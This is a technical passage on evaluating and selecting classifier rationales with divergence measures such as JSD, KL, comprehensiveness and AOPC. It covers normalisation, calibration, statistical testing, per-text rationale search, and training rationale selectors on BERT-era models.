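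The five shares in the table are the ones DeYoung and colleagues use to avoid this choice. In their formula, rₖ contains all the tokens up to the k-th cut:

aggregate comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σₖ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], for k from 0 to |B|

|B| is the number of cuts, here five. Read literally, the sum has a sixth term, k = 0, for which the tester removes nothing and the change is zero. Dividing by six makes every result five sixths of the plain average, so a program that divides by five will report scores 20% higher. To use the formula with JSD, a tester replaces the expression in brackets with the JSD score at each cut.

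Averaging makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the choice of cuts still gives some lengths more influence. Three of the five cuts are at 10% or below, which favours methods that rank the strongest evidence first. Without the 1% cut, method B would have the better average, 0.248 to 0.240.

Papers use the name AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", for different averages. DeYoung and colleagues use it for their five-cut average. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) removes tokens one at a time until none are left and averages the change over every step. In half of these steps, more than half of the text is missing, so the result depends much more than the five-cut average on how the classifier handles badly damaged input.

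Percentage cutoffs are also a problem for short texts. Sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so the top 1% is 0.16 of a token and the top 5% is 0.8. Both cutoffs become one token if rounded up and zero if rounded down. Token counts such as one, two and four are easier to interpret for texts this short.

### When removing more changes less

Longer rationales do not always score higher. In the review "A dull plot, but superb acting", removing only "superb" lowered the probability of a positive rating from 0.70 to 0.50, and removing only "dull" raised it to 0.95. Removing both could easily leave it near 0.70, which would give a JSD close to zero.

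Brandl and Eberle found something similar in long news articles in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (first posted in 2024 and since revised to cover newer models). They asked four open-weight language models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, to classify texts and pick out the words that supported the answer. They then masked those words step by step and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative.

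For short film-review sentences, the gap mostly fell and stayed down. For articles about possible forced labour, which averaged 945 tokens, it fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as masking continued. Brandl and Eberle suggest that these articles contain conflicting evidence, so that removing one influential phrase can change the meaning of others.

The order of masking probably contributed as well. Brandl and Eberle masked words greedily, at each step choosing those that reduced the gap most. Words that increase the gap when masked therefore come last, so the curve tends to dip and then recover. When they masked the same words in random order, the curve had no pronounced dip. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because they also ranked human rationales greedily, and those produced a weaker dip.

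After a rebound, a rationale's score at its full length can be lower than the score of its first few words. Unlike the measure in the experiment, JSD starts to rise again if the classifier's confidence recovers past its level with the full text. A plot of scores by length should therefore include the signed fall in the predicted class's probability.

Carton and colleagues use another kind of curve to check whether a rationale contains unnecessary words. They remove random tokens from the rationale, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and average over several random trials at each step. For comprehensiveness, removing a token from the rationale means putting it back into the text. If the prediction recovers as soon as a few tokens return, the rationale probably contained several pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own. A slow recovery can mean that the words support the prediction only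 in combination, or that many of the returned words were irrelevant. The sufficiency curve distinguishes these two cases, because removing part of a combination hurts the prediction much more than removing a few irrelevant words.

### Normalising by an empty text

Scores are harder to compare between classifiers, because removing the same words can change two classifiers' outputs differently for reasons unrelated to the rationale. For example, the classifiers may tend to predict different classes when the input contains no evidence.

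Carton and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It predicts "no attack" for an empty text. If it also predicts "no attack" for a polite comment, removing words from that comment will hardly change the prediction, no matter which words are removed, so every rationale for that class will get a low comprehensiveness score.

Carton and colleagues normalise comprehensiveness by dividing the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed by the fall when the whole text is blanked out. They also cap the result at 1. Chrysostomou and Aletras later used normalised comprehensiveness too. On FEVER, a dataset of claims that a text either supports or refutes, removing human-marked evidence had more effect on "refutes" predictions than on "supports" predictions before normalisation. Afterwards the two classes were about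 even, which suggests that the classifier leaned towards "supports" by default. On film reviews and MultiRC, the differences between classes remained after normalisation, so a default class cannot explain them.

The equivalent normalisation for JSD divides the score by the JSD between p and the prediction for an empty text. Suppose the classifier gives each class 0.25 when the text is empty. The empty-text score for the Geneva article is then 0.348 bits, and the rationale's score of 0.241 bits normalises to 0.69. If the classifier instead gives World 0.60 and the other classes 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 for an empty text, the empty-text score is only 0.093 bits and the normalised score is 2.6.

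A value above 1 is valid. Without "minister" and "Geneva", the remaining words about oil point towards Business, which moves the prediction further than removing every word does. Capping the value at 1 would hide this. Empty-text scores close to zero, as with polite Wikipedia comments, are a more serious problem because tiny changes then produce huge ratios. Adding up the scores over all the texts before dividing can reduce this problem. A tester who excludes such texts instead should report how many there were.

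An empty text is very unlike the training data, so the classifier's output for it may be partly accidental. However, using an empty text adds little computation. It takes one extra run for the whole dataset if the empty input is always the same, or one per text if the tester replaces every token with a mask.

Normalisation does not stabilise a classifier's behaviour. Carton and colleagues tracked RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, during training and found that its accuracy settled after the first pass through the data, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency sometimes kept fluctuating, even after normalisation. A small difference in scores between two classifiers might therefore have been reversed if training had stopped slightly earlier or later.

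### Normalising by the attainable limits

Classifiers also differ in how widely they spread their reliance. Edin and colleagues show the effect with two simple models, each of which adds up four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every feature is 1, both models return 1. Each model's weights give its correct explanation, so a tester can remove the features in the right order, largest weight first. Over the four steps, the output of f₁ falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂ gets the better score because it relies mostly on one feature.

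Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues compare a model in which either of two features is enough with one that needs both. The worst possible feature order for explaining the second model scores 0.65, higher than the 0.60 for the best possible order for the first.

To correct for this, Edin and colleagues find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could achieve for a given model and text:

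normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's displayed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which puts the result between 0 and 1.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. For short texts, Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing the words, and ten words have more than 3.6 million orders. Many orders pass through the same sets of removed words, so they could have avoided most of this work by storing the prediction for each set. Ten words have only 1,024 sets, and those predictions are enough to calculate the exact limits. For longer texts they used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. With five partial orders, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. For AG News classifiers, the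 limits did not settle until the search kept a thousand partial orders.

The highest attainable score varied a lot. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDb and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but mediocre for the BERT classifier.

Edin and colleagues then checked how much normalisation changed the rankings. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for comprehensiveness on longer texts:

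| Dataset | Ranking of classifiers | Ranking of scoring methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Normalisation changed the order of classifiers more than the order of scoring methods on all five datasets, and on AG News little of the original order of classifiers remained. SNLI was an exception for sufficiency, where the order of classifiers did not change. The study had only twelve classifiers in total, so the figures in the middle column are based on few comparisons.

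The order of scoring methods barely changed, as one would expect. For one text and one classifier, every method has the same limits, so normalising can't change which method scores best. It can change the average over many texts, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising when comparing different models, even two copies of one model trained from different random starting points, but consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model.

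The same approach works for JSD at a fixed length. Scoring all 45 pairs of words in the Rangers headline gives both the highest attainable score for a two-word rationale and the average for the random control. The highest attainable score is more useful here than the theoretical maximum for p, which allows for any prediction, because the classifier can return only the predictions that shortened versions of the headline produce.

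### Calibration and temperature

Two classifiers can make identical decisions and still have different JSD scores because one is more confident. Many developers adjust this confidence after training by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but never changes which class has the highest probability. The usual aim is calibration, which means that predictions made with a probability of 0.80 are right about 80% of the time.

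With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin between the two logits. The table gives JSD scores, in bits, for three texts at two temperatures.

| Margin before and after removal | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0106 |
| 1 → 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0012 |
| 2 → −2 | 0.473 | 0.076 |

In the top row, the removal lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.998 to 0.982 at temperature 1, and from 0.88 to 0.79 at temperature 3. The score more than doubles at the higher temperature, although the network, the text and both decisions are the same. In the other two rows, the score falls to between a sixth and an eighth of its value at temperature 1. The ranking of the texts also changes. The middle row's score is about twice the top row's at temperature 1, but about a ninth of it at temperature 3.

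Temperature matters less when comparing rationales for one prediction. In a two-class task, it can't change how the score ranks rationales whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability. With more classes it can, because a higher temperature gives more weight to unlikely classes.

Dividing by the empty-text score does not solve the problem and can make it worse. If the classifier returns 50/50 for an empty text, the normalised score in the top row is 0.016 at temperature 1 and 0.082 at temperature 3. That is a fivefold difference, compared with a twofold difference before dividing.

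It is better to calibrate each classifier on held-out texts before comparing their scores, and to report the temperature. Calibration at least gives both classifiers' probabilities the same meaning. For two-class tasks, the tester can also report the change in the margin. Temperature divides every change in the margin by the same number, so it affects the size of the results but not the order of the texts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models built to make quick decisions, takes a similar precaution by reporting comprehensiveness on two scales, one of which is probability.

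### Averages and paired tests

The mean JSD over a dataset can be misleading because the scores are usually very uneven. If 90 texts score 0.01 bits and ten score 0.80, the median is 0.01 but the mean is 0.089, which isn't close to any text's score. Reporting both, or plotting the whole distribution, shows that the rationales mattered a lot for a few texts and hardly at all for the rest. Separate averages for each predicted class are also useful, since a classifier that favours one class will tend to produce low scores for the texts it assigns to that class.

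When two scoring methods explain the same predictions, the tester should compare their faithfulness scores text by text. Some predictions are easier to change than others, whichever method chose the words, and subtracting one method's score from the other's for each text removes most of this variation.

Suppose two methods have mean scores of 0.14 and 0.12 bits on the same 200 texts. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 bits, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.9. If the tester treats them as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.020 bits. This is as large as the observed difference, which could therefore easily be luck. Pairing the scores by text reduces the standard error to 0.0063 bits. The difference is then more than three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

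Because JSD scores are uneven, a bootstrap is a sensible way to get a confidence interval. The tester draws 200 texts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and computes the mean difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses this procedure, also with 1,000 repetitions, for its calibration measures and for the accuracy changes its perturbations cause.

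The tester should average the control scores within each text, then bootstrap by resampling whole texts. With 20 random controls for each of 200 texts, there are 4,000 control scores, but scores from the same text resemble each other. Treating all 4,000 as independent would make the interval much too narrow.

Such an interval shows only how the result might change with other texts and the same classifier. A claim about a type of classifier or a way of training requires training several separate copies and reporting the spread between them. Testing many methods, datasets and lengths makes it likely that some difference will look convincing by chance, so it helps to choose the main comparison before seeing the results.

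### What to report

Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness evaluation into three parts: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, what counts as a good response to each, and how the tester combines the results. Their formal framework covers only scores for the predicted class, so JSD doesn't quite fit it when there are more than two classes, but the three parts are still a useful guide to what a reader needs to know. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that give every feature an importance score. They argue that the results of these methods have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them.

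For a JSD comparison, a short table can contain everything necessary. This one describes an invented study that uses the figures from the paired test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | One BERT classifier for AG News, last checkpoint, temperature 1.4 fitted on validation texts |
| Texts | 200 test articles, none excluded |
| Removal method | Mask tokens; method A also ahead under deletion |
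| Length | Top 10% of tokens, rounded up, for both methods |
| JSD, mean | A 0.14 bits, B 0.12 bits |
| JSD, median | A 0.06 bits, B 0.05 bits |
| Mean fall in predicted class | A 0.17, B 0.15 |
| Random control | 0.03 bits, from 20 draws per article |
| Paired difference | 0.020 bits, 95% interval 0.008 to 0.032 |
| Articles won | A 121, B 70, tied 9 |
| Normalisation | None, because both methods explain the same classifier |

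## Using the divergence to select or train rationales

A tester can also use the divergence scores to choose a rationale, by generating several candidates for the same prediction and keeping the one whose removal changes the model's output most. A developer can also train a network to pick the words with the largest possible effect on the output.

People who extract rationales usually pick a feature scoring method, a length and a type (scattered top tokens or one unbroken span), then apply them to a whole dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed using the score to choose these settings for each text, because fixed settings rarely suit every text. It is hard to know in advance which settings will work well. LIME, for example, gave more comprehensive rationales than gradient-scaled attention on MultiRC but less comprehensive ones on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

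### Choosing a rationale for each text

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the complete text and record the full prediction p.
2. Score every token with each feature scoring method.
3. For each method and each length k, from one token up to a cap N, form two candidates: the k highest-scoring tokens, and the span of k neighbouring tokens with the highest total score.
4. Mask each candidate in turn, run the classifier again, and compute the JSD between p and the reduced prediction q.
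5. Keep the candidate with the highest JSD score.

With i for the scoring method, k for the length and t for the type, the selected rationale is:

R\* = the candidate (i, k, t) with the largest JSD(p, qᵢₖₜ)

A tester can also fix one or two of these settings and search over the rest. Other measures of change can replace JSD, and most did about as well in the comparison described earlier.

For the headline "Rangers sign striker as club shares jump, by Dan Moore", a cap of 20% allows two words. The full prediction is 0.03 for World, 0.80 for Sports, 0.15 for Business and 0.02 for Science. Here are three candidates from two imaginary scoring methods, with invented predictions:

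| Masked words | Source | World | Sports | Business | Science | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moore" | Method A, top token | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| "Moore", "shares" | Method A, top two tokens | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| "Dan Moore" | Method B, best two-word span | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.101 |

The search keeps "Dan Moore". With method A alone, it would keep "Moore" and drop "shares". The word "shares" pushes the classifier towards Business, so masking it undoes most of the effect of masking "Moore". With a fixed length of two words, method A would have had to include "shares".

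Because JSD measures the size of a change in the prediction but not its direction, the search can also select evidence against the prediction, as it would with "dull" in the positive film review. A simple precaution is to discard any candidate whose removal raises the predicted class's probability, then pick the highest-scoring candidate that remains.

### Results on four datasets

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the procedure in 2022 on BERT-era classifiers. SciBERT in the table is a version of BERT trained on scientific text.

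| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words | Cap on length | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 2 | 18 | 20% | BERT |
| AG News | Topic of a news article | 4 | 36 | 20% | BERT |
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment, from a trial abstract | 3 | 363 | 10% | SciBERT |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a passage is true | 2 | 305 | 20% | RoBERTa |

Two of the six scoring methods use attention, either alone or multiplied by its gradient. A third, input-times-gradient, multiplies each token's representation by its gradient. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The sixth method is LIME.

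The results below are normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both. The fixed settings use whichever scoring method did best on the dataset.

| Measure and setting | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, fixed top tokens | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensiveness, fixed span | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
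| Comprehensiveness, everything chosen per text | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency, fixed top tokens | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Sufficiency, fixed span | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Sufficiency, everything chosen per text | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness increased on all four datasets, most on MultiRC, where it rose from 0.47 to 0.69. Sufficiency was below the best fixed setting on all four.

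Most of the gain in comprehensiveness came from choosing the scoring method. For top tokens on MultiRC, choosing only the length raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.46, and choosing only the method raised it to 0.59. On SST and AG News, choosing only the method matched the full search, although the paper's text says the full search beat every other setting on every dataset.

The average length of the selected rationales also fell, from 20% of the text to about 16% on SST and AG News and 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. The fixed length was also the maximum, so the average was almost certain to fall. The reduction is less than one word per sentence on SST but about 15 tokens on MultiRC.

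On SST, the comprehensiveness of top-token rationales oddly fell by about a fifth for attention and DeepLift when the search chose only the length. With two classes and the fixed length among the candidates, this should happen only on texts where masking some tokens makes the classifier more confident. Such texts are probably too rare to explain so large a drop, so the two procedures may have rounded the number of tokens differently.

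### The cost of the search

Each candidate rationale requires one run of the classifier (a forward pass). A MultiRC text of average length has 61 possible rationale lengths under the 20% cap. Testing every length with six scoring methods and two rationale types therefore takes 732 runs for one explanation, in addition to computing the importance scores. LIME's scores alone take considerably longer to compute than the search for a length.

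Chrysostomou and Aletras reduced the cost by testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text instead of one token at a time. This leaves ten lengths on MultiRC, or 120 runs, however long the text is. These are their figures for top-token rationales with the length and scoring method chosen per text:

| Step | MultiRC, seconds per text | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | Evidence Inference, seconds per text | Evidence Inference, comprehensiveness |
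|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 3.07 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Steps of 2% made the search about seven times faster on these long texts and barely reduced comprehensiveness. Coarse steps lowered comprehensiveness more for spans. On Evidence Inference, it fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with steps of 2% and to 0.62 with steps of 5%. On SST and AG News, 2% of a typical text is less than one token, so steps of that size could not speed up the search.

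Two other shortcuts failed. Averaging the six methods' scores into a single ranking, which needs only one search, gave worse results than the best single method. Stopping the search once longer rationales barely raised the score worked poorly on long texts, because the search often stopped before reaching all the important words.

### Selecting and evaluating by the same quantity

The gain in comprehensiveness is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because the search selects rationales by almost the same criterion that the evaluation uses. The search maximises JSD, and the evaluation measures the fall in the predicted class's probability. When there are only two classes, these measures usually rank candidates the same way.

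Even meaningless candidates would show a gain under these conditions. Suppose that masking a random set of words lowers the predicted class's probability by between 0 and 0.30, with every value equally likely. The average drop is 0.15 for one random set and 0.26 for the best of six. A fair control for the search is therefore the best of an equal number of random rationales of the same lengths. Chrysostomou and Aletras included random scores only as another fixed method.

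Their ablation has the same weakness. Comprehensiveness fell as they removed scoring methods from the pool (on Evidence Inference, from 0.84 to 0.70 without gradient-scaled attention), and they took this as a sign that the procedure works. But removing candidates from a pool can never raise its highest score, whatever the scores mean.

The classifier gives the same output each time, so the gain isn't luck, and masking the selected words really does change the prediction by that much. If faithfulness is defined as the size of this change, the search has found the most faithful candidate. But the change also includes the classifier's reaction to damaged text, so a search for the largest change will favour candidates that provoke such a reaction.

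The earlier comparison of removal methods shows how selecting rationales by score can go wrong. Suppose the only candidates for the Rangers headline were "Rangers" with "striker" and "club" with "shares". With mask tokens, these pairs scored 0.023 and 0.007 bits, so the search would choose the first. With deletion, they scored 0.002 and 0.036 bits. A tester who selected and evaluated with masks would report an improvement of 0.016 bits over the second pair, but evaluating the same choice with deletion would show a loss of 0.034 bits.

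The evaluation should differ meaningfully from the selection. Using a different removal method for evaluation takes little extra work, and it reveals rationales that scored well because of the particular way the first method damaged the input. Switching from JSD to total variation distance would achieve much less, because both measures compare the same two predictions.

Sufficiency is a better check, since the search never runs the classifier on the rationale alone. But sufficiency favours longer rationales, so the cleanest comparison is with length and type fixed and the search choosing only the scoring method. For top tokens, sufficiency rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on AG News, but fell from 0.68 to 0.63 on SST, from 0.43 to 0.38 on Evidence Inference and from 0.12 to 0.09 on MultiRC.

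These comparisons are a strict test of the search, because they use the best fixed method for each dataset, which a practitioner wouldn't know in advance. When the search was compared with each of the six methods separately, its rationales were significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons. This supports Chrysostomou and Aletras's more modest claim that with the search, people don't have to guess which scoring method to use.

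Letting the search also choose the rationale type is harder to justify. On Evidence Inference, fixed spans had a sufficiency of 0.85 and fixed top tokens 0.43. The full search scored 0.49, so it probably chose scattered tokens for most abstracts. These tokens changed the prediction more when masked, but spans were much better at supporting it on their own. Fixing the type in advance is therefore better for someone who wants a passage that a reader can check.

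### Optimising the metric directly

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) draw a more radical conclusion from the same overlap. They suggest that if a metric measures the quality of an explanation, researchers could search directly for the explanation that scores highest on it. Researchers usually design an explanation method around another idea, such as gradients, and hope it scores well.

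A metric is called solvable because it is possible to search for the explanation that scores best on it. An explanation e\* solves metric m for text x if m(x, e\*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e. Computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency takes only the text, the classifier and the explanation, and whoever produces the explanation has all three. Testing a classifier is different because the tester hides the correct labels from it.

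One study searched for token rankings that maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each averaged over every step as tokens are removed from or added to the text in order of importance. The score depends only on that order, but a sentence of 19 words, the average in the study's data, has about 10¹⁷ possible orders. The study therefore used beam search, building rankings from the most important token down and keeping the best 100 partial rankings at each step.

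The search works because the metric is a sum with one term per step, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. It would work unchanged with a sum of JSD scores over the same steps, which has the same property.

On a RoBERTa classifier for SST, the results were:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
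| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME took. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested this in several ways. Their search did best on the share of words that had to be removed before the decision flipped, which it did not target, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. It was also close to the top on how often removing the single most important word flipped the decision. LIME did better on the correlation between each word's importance and the effect of removing it alone, at 0.527 to 0.438.

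They also checked whether the rankings depended on unusual combinations of words by adding random noise to the ranking order. The beam-search rankings lost quality slightly faster than the others, but stayed ahead on comprehensiveness even after many words had swapped places.

All these tests still delete words from the same classifier's input, so a ranking could pass them all because of how the classifier reacts to gaps. A further experiment by Zhou and Shah avoids this problem. They randomised the labels of the training sentences and inserted words that revealed the new labels, so a classifier could succeed only by using those words. They then checked how many of the inserted words each explanation ranked at the top.

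When they inserted single words, beam search and LIME both found all of them. When they inserted whole sentences for one class only, beam search found 92% of the inserted words and LIME found 84%. When they inserted sentences for both classes, beam search found 67% and LIME found 72%. They explain that deleting a sentence typical of one class doesn't produce text typical of the other, so the metric doesn't match this kind of ground truth. Optimising the metric did no obvious harm here, but it helped most when the planted evidence happened to suit the metric.

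Zhou and Shah conclude that practitioners should use the search, and that researchers should stop treating a high score as an achievement in itself. For any explanation method, one can define a metric on which it wins. If the metric is closeness to LIME's scores, for example, LIME gets a perfect score. They prefer to judge explanations by whether they measurably help people with a task, such as finding a spurious correlation.

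Their case is strongest for someone who already accepts the metric as a definition of faithfulness. If it is treated as a rough proxy instead, the narrower search by Chrysostomou and Aletras may be safer. It considers only candidates that some scoring method already ranks highly, so a set of words can't be chosen merely because masking it disrupts the classifier. This protection is limited because some scoring methods also work by perturbing the text.

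### Training a selector with a divergence

Searching for a rationale does not change the classifier, and the search must be repeated for every text. The alternative is to train a selector, like the generator of Lei and colleagues, to pick words for a predictor to use. The usual training criterion is maximum mutual information (MMI), which requires the selected words to carry as much information as possible about the correct label. In practice, the selector and predictor both learn to reduce the predictor's error on the selected words.

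*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) objects that MMI rewards words that merely correlate with the label. For example, good beer brands tend to make beers that both look and taste good, so a reviewer's comments about taste help to predict the appearance rating. A selector trained with MMI may then highlight those comments.

Their alternative, maximum remaining discrepancy, turns the erasure test into a training objective by looking at the text that remains after the selector removes its chosen words. Removing the comments about appearance should change the prediction, but removing irrelevant words or the comments about taste should not, because the comments about appearance are still there.

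Two networks learn in alternation. With p for the predictor's output on the full text, q for its output on the remaining text and y for the correct label:

predictor minimises: cross-entropy(y, p) + cross-entropy(y, q)

selector minimises: −KL(p‖q) + λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

In each round, the selector chooses words, and the predictor learns to predict the label from both the full text and the remaining text. Training then freezes the predictor and adjusts the selector to increase the KL divergence between the two predictions. The penalties resemble those of Lei and colleagues, but the first now keeps the share of selected words near a target s. As before, zₜ marks the selected words.

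Training the predictor on the remaining text includes texts with gaps in its training distribution. It also discourages the selector from leaking the label through the positions of the gaps. If the selector did this, the predictor would learn to infer the label from the gaps, q would stay close to p, and the selector's objective would get worse.

#### Why KL

Liu and colleagues give no reason for choosing KL over JSD. They use KL(q‖p) to derive the criterion and KL(p‖q) for training. But there is a good argument for using KL(p‖q), which one of their toy examples helps to show.

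In the example, a beer's brand is good or bad with equal probability. Its taste and its appearance each match the brand 90% of the time, and the label matches the appearance 90% of the time. Someone who reads only that the taste is good can predict a good rating for appearance with a probability of 0.756. Assuming ideal predictions, the two criteria give these values in bits:

| Selected words | Information about the label (MMI) | Average KL(p‖q) after removal |
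|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 0 | 0 |
| Comments about taste | 0.198 | 0 |
| Comments about appearance | 0.531 | 0.333 |

MMI gives the selector some reward for moving from irrelevant words to words about taste. The new criterion gives no reward for that move, so the selector has no incentive to settle on words about taste instead of words about appearance.

The 0.333 bits are exactly the information about the label that the comments about appearance add for someone who has read the rest. This holds in general when p and q are the true probabilities of the label, and statisticians call the quantity conditional mutual information. JSD and KL(q‖p) don't have this property. The new criterion still measures information about the label but subtracts what the other words already supply, so it departs less from mutual information than the paper's title suggests.

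Most of the training signal in this example comes from the 18% of reviews in which taste and appearance disagree. Removing the comments about appearance gives a KL of 1.40 bits in those reviews but only 0.098 bits in the other 82%, so the disagreements account for about three quarters of the average. If good-looking beers always tasted good in the dataset, the selector would have no signal for distinguishing comments about taste from comments about appearance.

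KL and JSD also behave differently during training. Suppose the predictor gives a class a probability of 0.95 on the full text, and the selector has brought it down to 0.50 on the remaining text. As the margin between the two logits moves further against that class, KL initially rises at 0.45 nats per unit and JSD at 0.12. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the rate is 0.94 for KL and 0.02 for JSD. Texts whose prediction the selector has already reversed would therefore keep a strong influence on training under KL but have little under JSD, which might let the selector improve more on other texts. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that compares the two.

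#### Results

The experiments covered three aspects of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, with about 10%, 20% or 30% of the text selected. Performance was measured by the F1 overlap between the selected words and those that people had marked. Most experiments used GRUs, an older type of recurrent network.

The new criterion had the highest F1 in 17 of the 18 settings. In the other, hotel cleanliness at 10%, the paper bolds the new criterion's 36.6 as the best result, but a rival method scored 37.6. The largest gain was for the feel of the beer on the palate, where F1 rose 10.4 points, from 53.1 to 63.5. The median gain over the strongest rival was under two points. With BERT, F1 on beer appearance rose from 39.0 to 54.6, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 8.8.

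Earlier sections called overlap with human markings plausibility. Liu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that annotators based the labels on the marked passages, so the overlap shows whether the selector found what caused the label. That is reasonable for their purpose, because they want to explain how texts relate to labels, not how a particular classifier works. But their results therefore provide little evidence about whether training with a divergence produces faithful rationales.

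The method also gives up the guarantee in Lei and colleagues' design that unselected words can't contribute to the prediction, because its predictor learns from the full text and can use any of it. A large KL after training may also partly reflect the predictor adapting to the selector, so it can't be read as a score for a separate, existing classifier.

### Evidence that repeats itself

The same group has since moved away from output predictions altogether. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of reviews like "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much," where either half is enough to show that the review is positive. Once a selector trained with MMI has found one half, adding the other barely improves the prediction, so training does little to encourage selecting both.

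Training on the remaining text has the opposite problem. If the selector removes only one half, the other keeps q close to p, so the selector gets almost no reward until it removes both. The search over scored candidates has this difficulty too, but it can test both halves together if some scoring method ranks them both highly. A selector in training has to reach that combination by small steps.

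The 2025 paper proposes maximising the length, or norm, of the vector that the encoder produces from the selected words. Trained networks tend to respond strongly to features they have learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones, so a long vector should indicate words that the network can use. The paper reports better rationales than MMI and several of its variants on four text datasets, and results comparable to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. However, a long vector doesn't show which class the words support or whether removing them would change the prediction.

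Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, keep the predictions and test both sides at once. Their method, MaRC, explains an existing classifier and needs no trained selector. For each text, it gives every word a weight λ between 0 and 1 and creates two blended inputs:

x̃ = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b

x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·b

Here x is the original text and b is a row of padding tokens. The first input, x̃, keeps the rationale, and the second, x̃ᶜ, keeps everything else. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the class score on x̃ and lower it on x̃ᶜ, with a penalty on the total weight. Each word's weight also spreads to its neighbours, which favours connected passages.

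The rationale for the food review should include both halves. The first input needs only one of them, but the class would still score highly on x̃ᶜ if the other half stayed there. The penalty has to be small enough to make the second half worth including.

MaRC uses the score of one class, typically the logarithm of its probability. This logarithm has no lower limit, so lowering the probability on x̃ᶜ from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the objective as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01. Replacing the term for x̃ᶜ with −JSD(p, q), where q is the prediction for x̃ᶜ, would remove this incentive and take the other classes into account.

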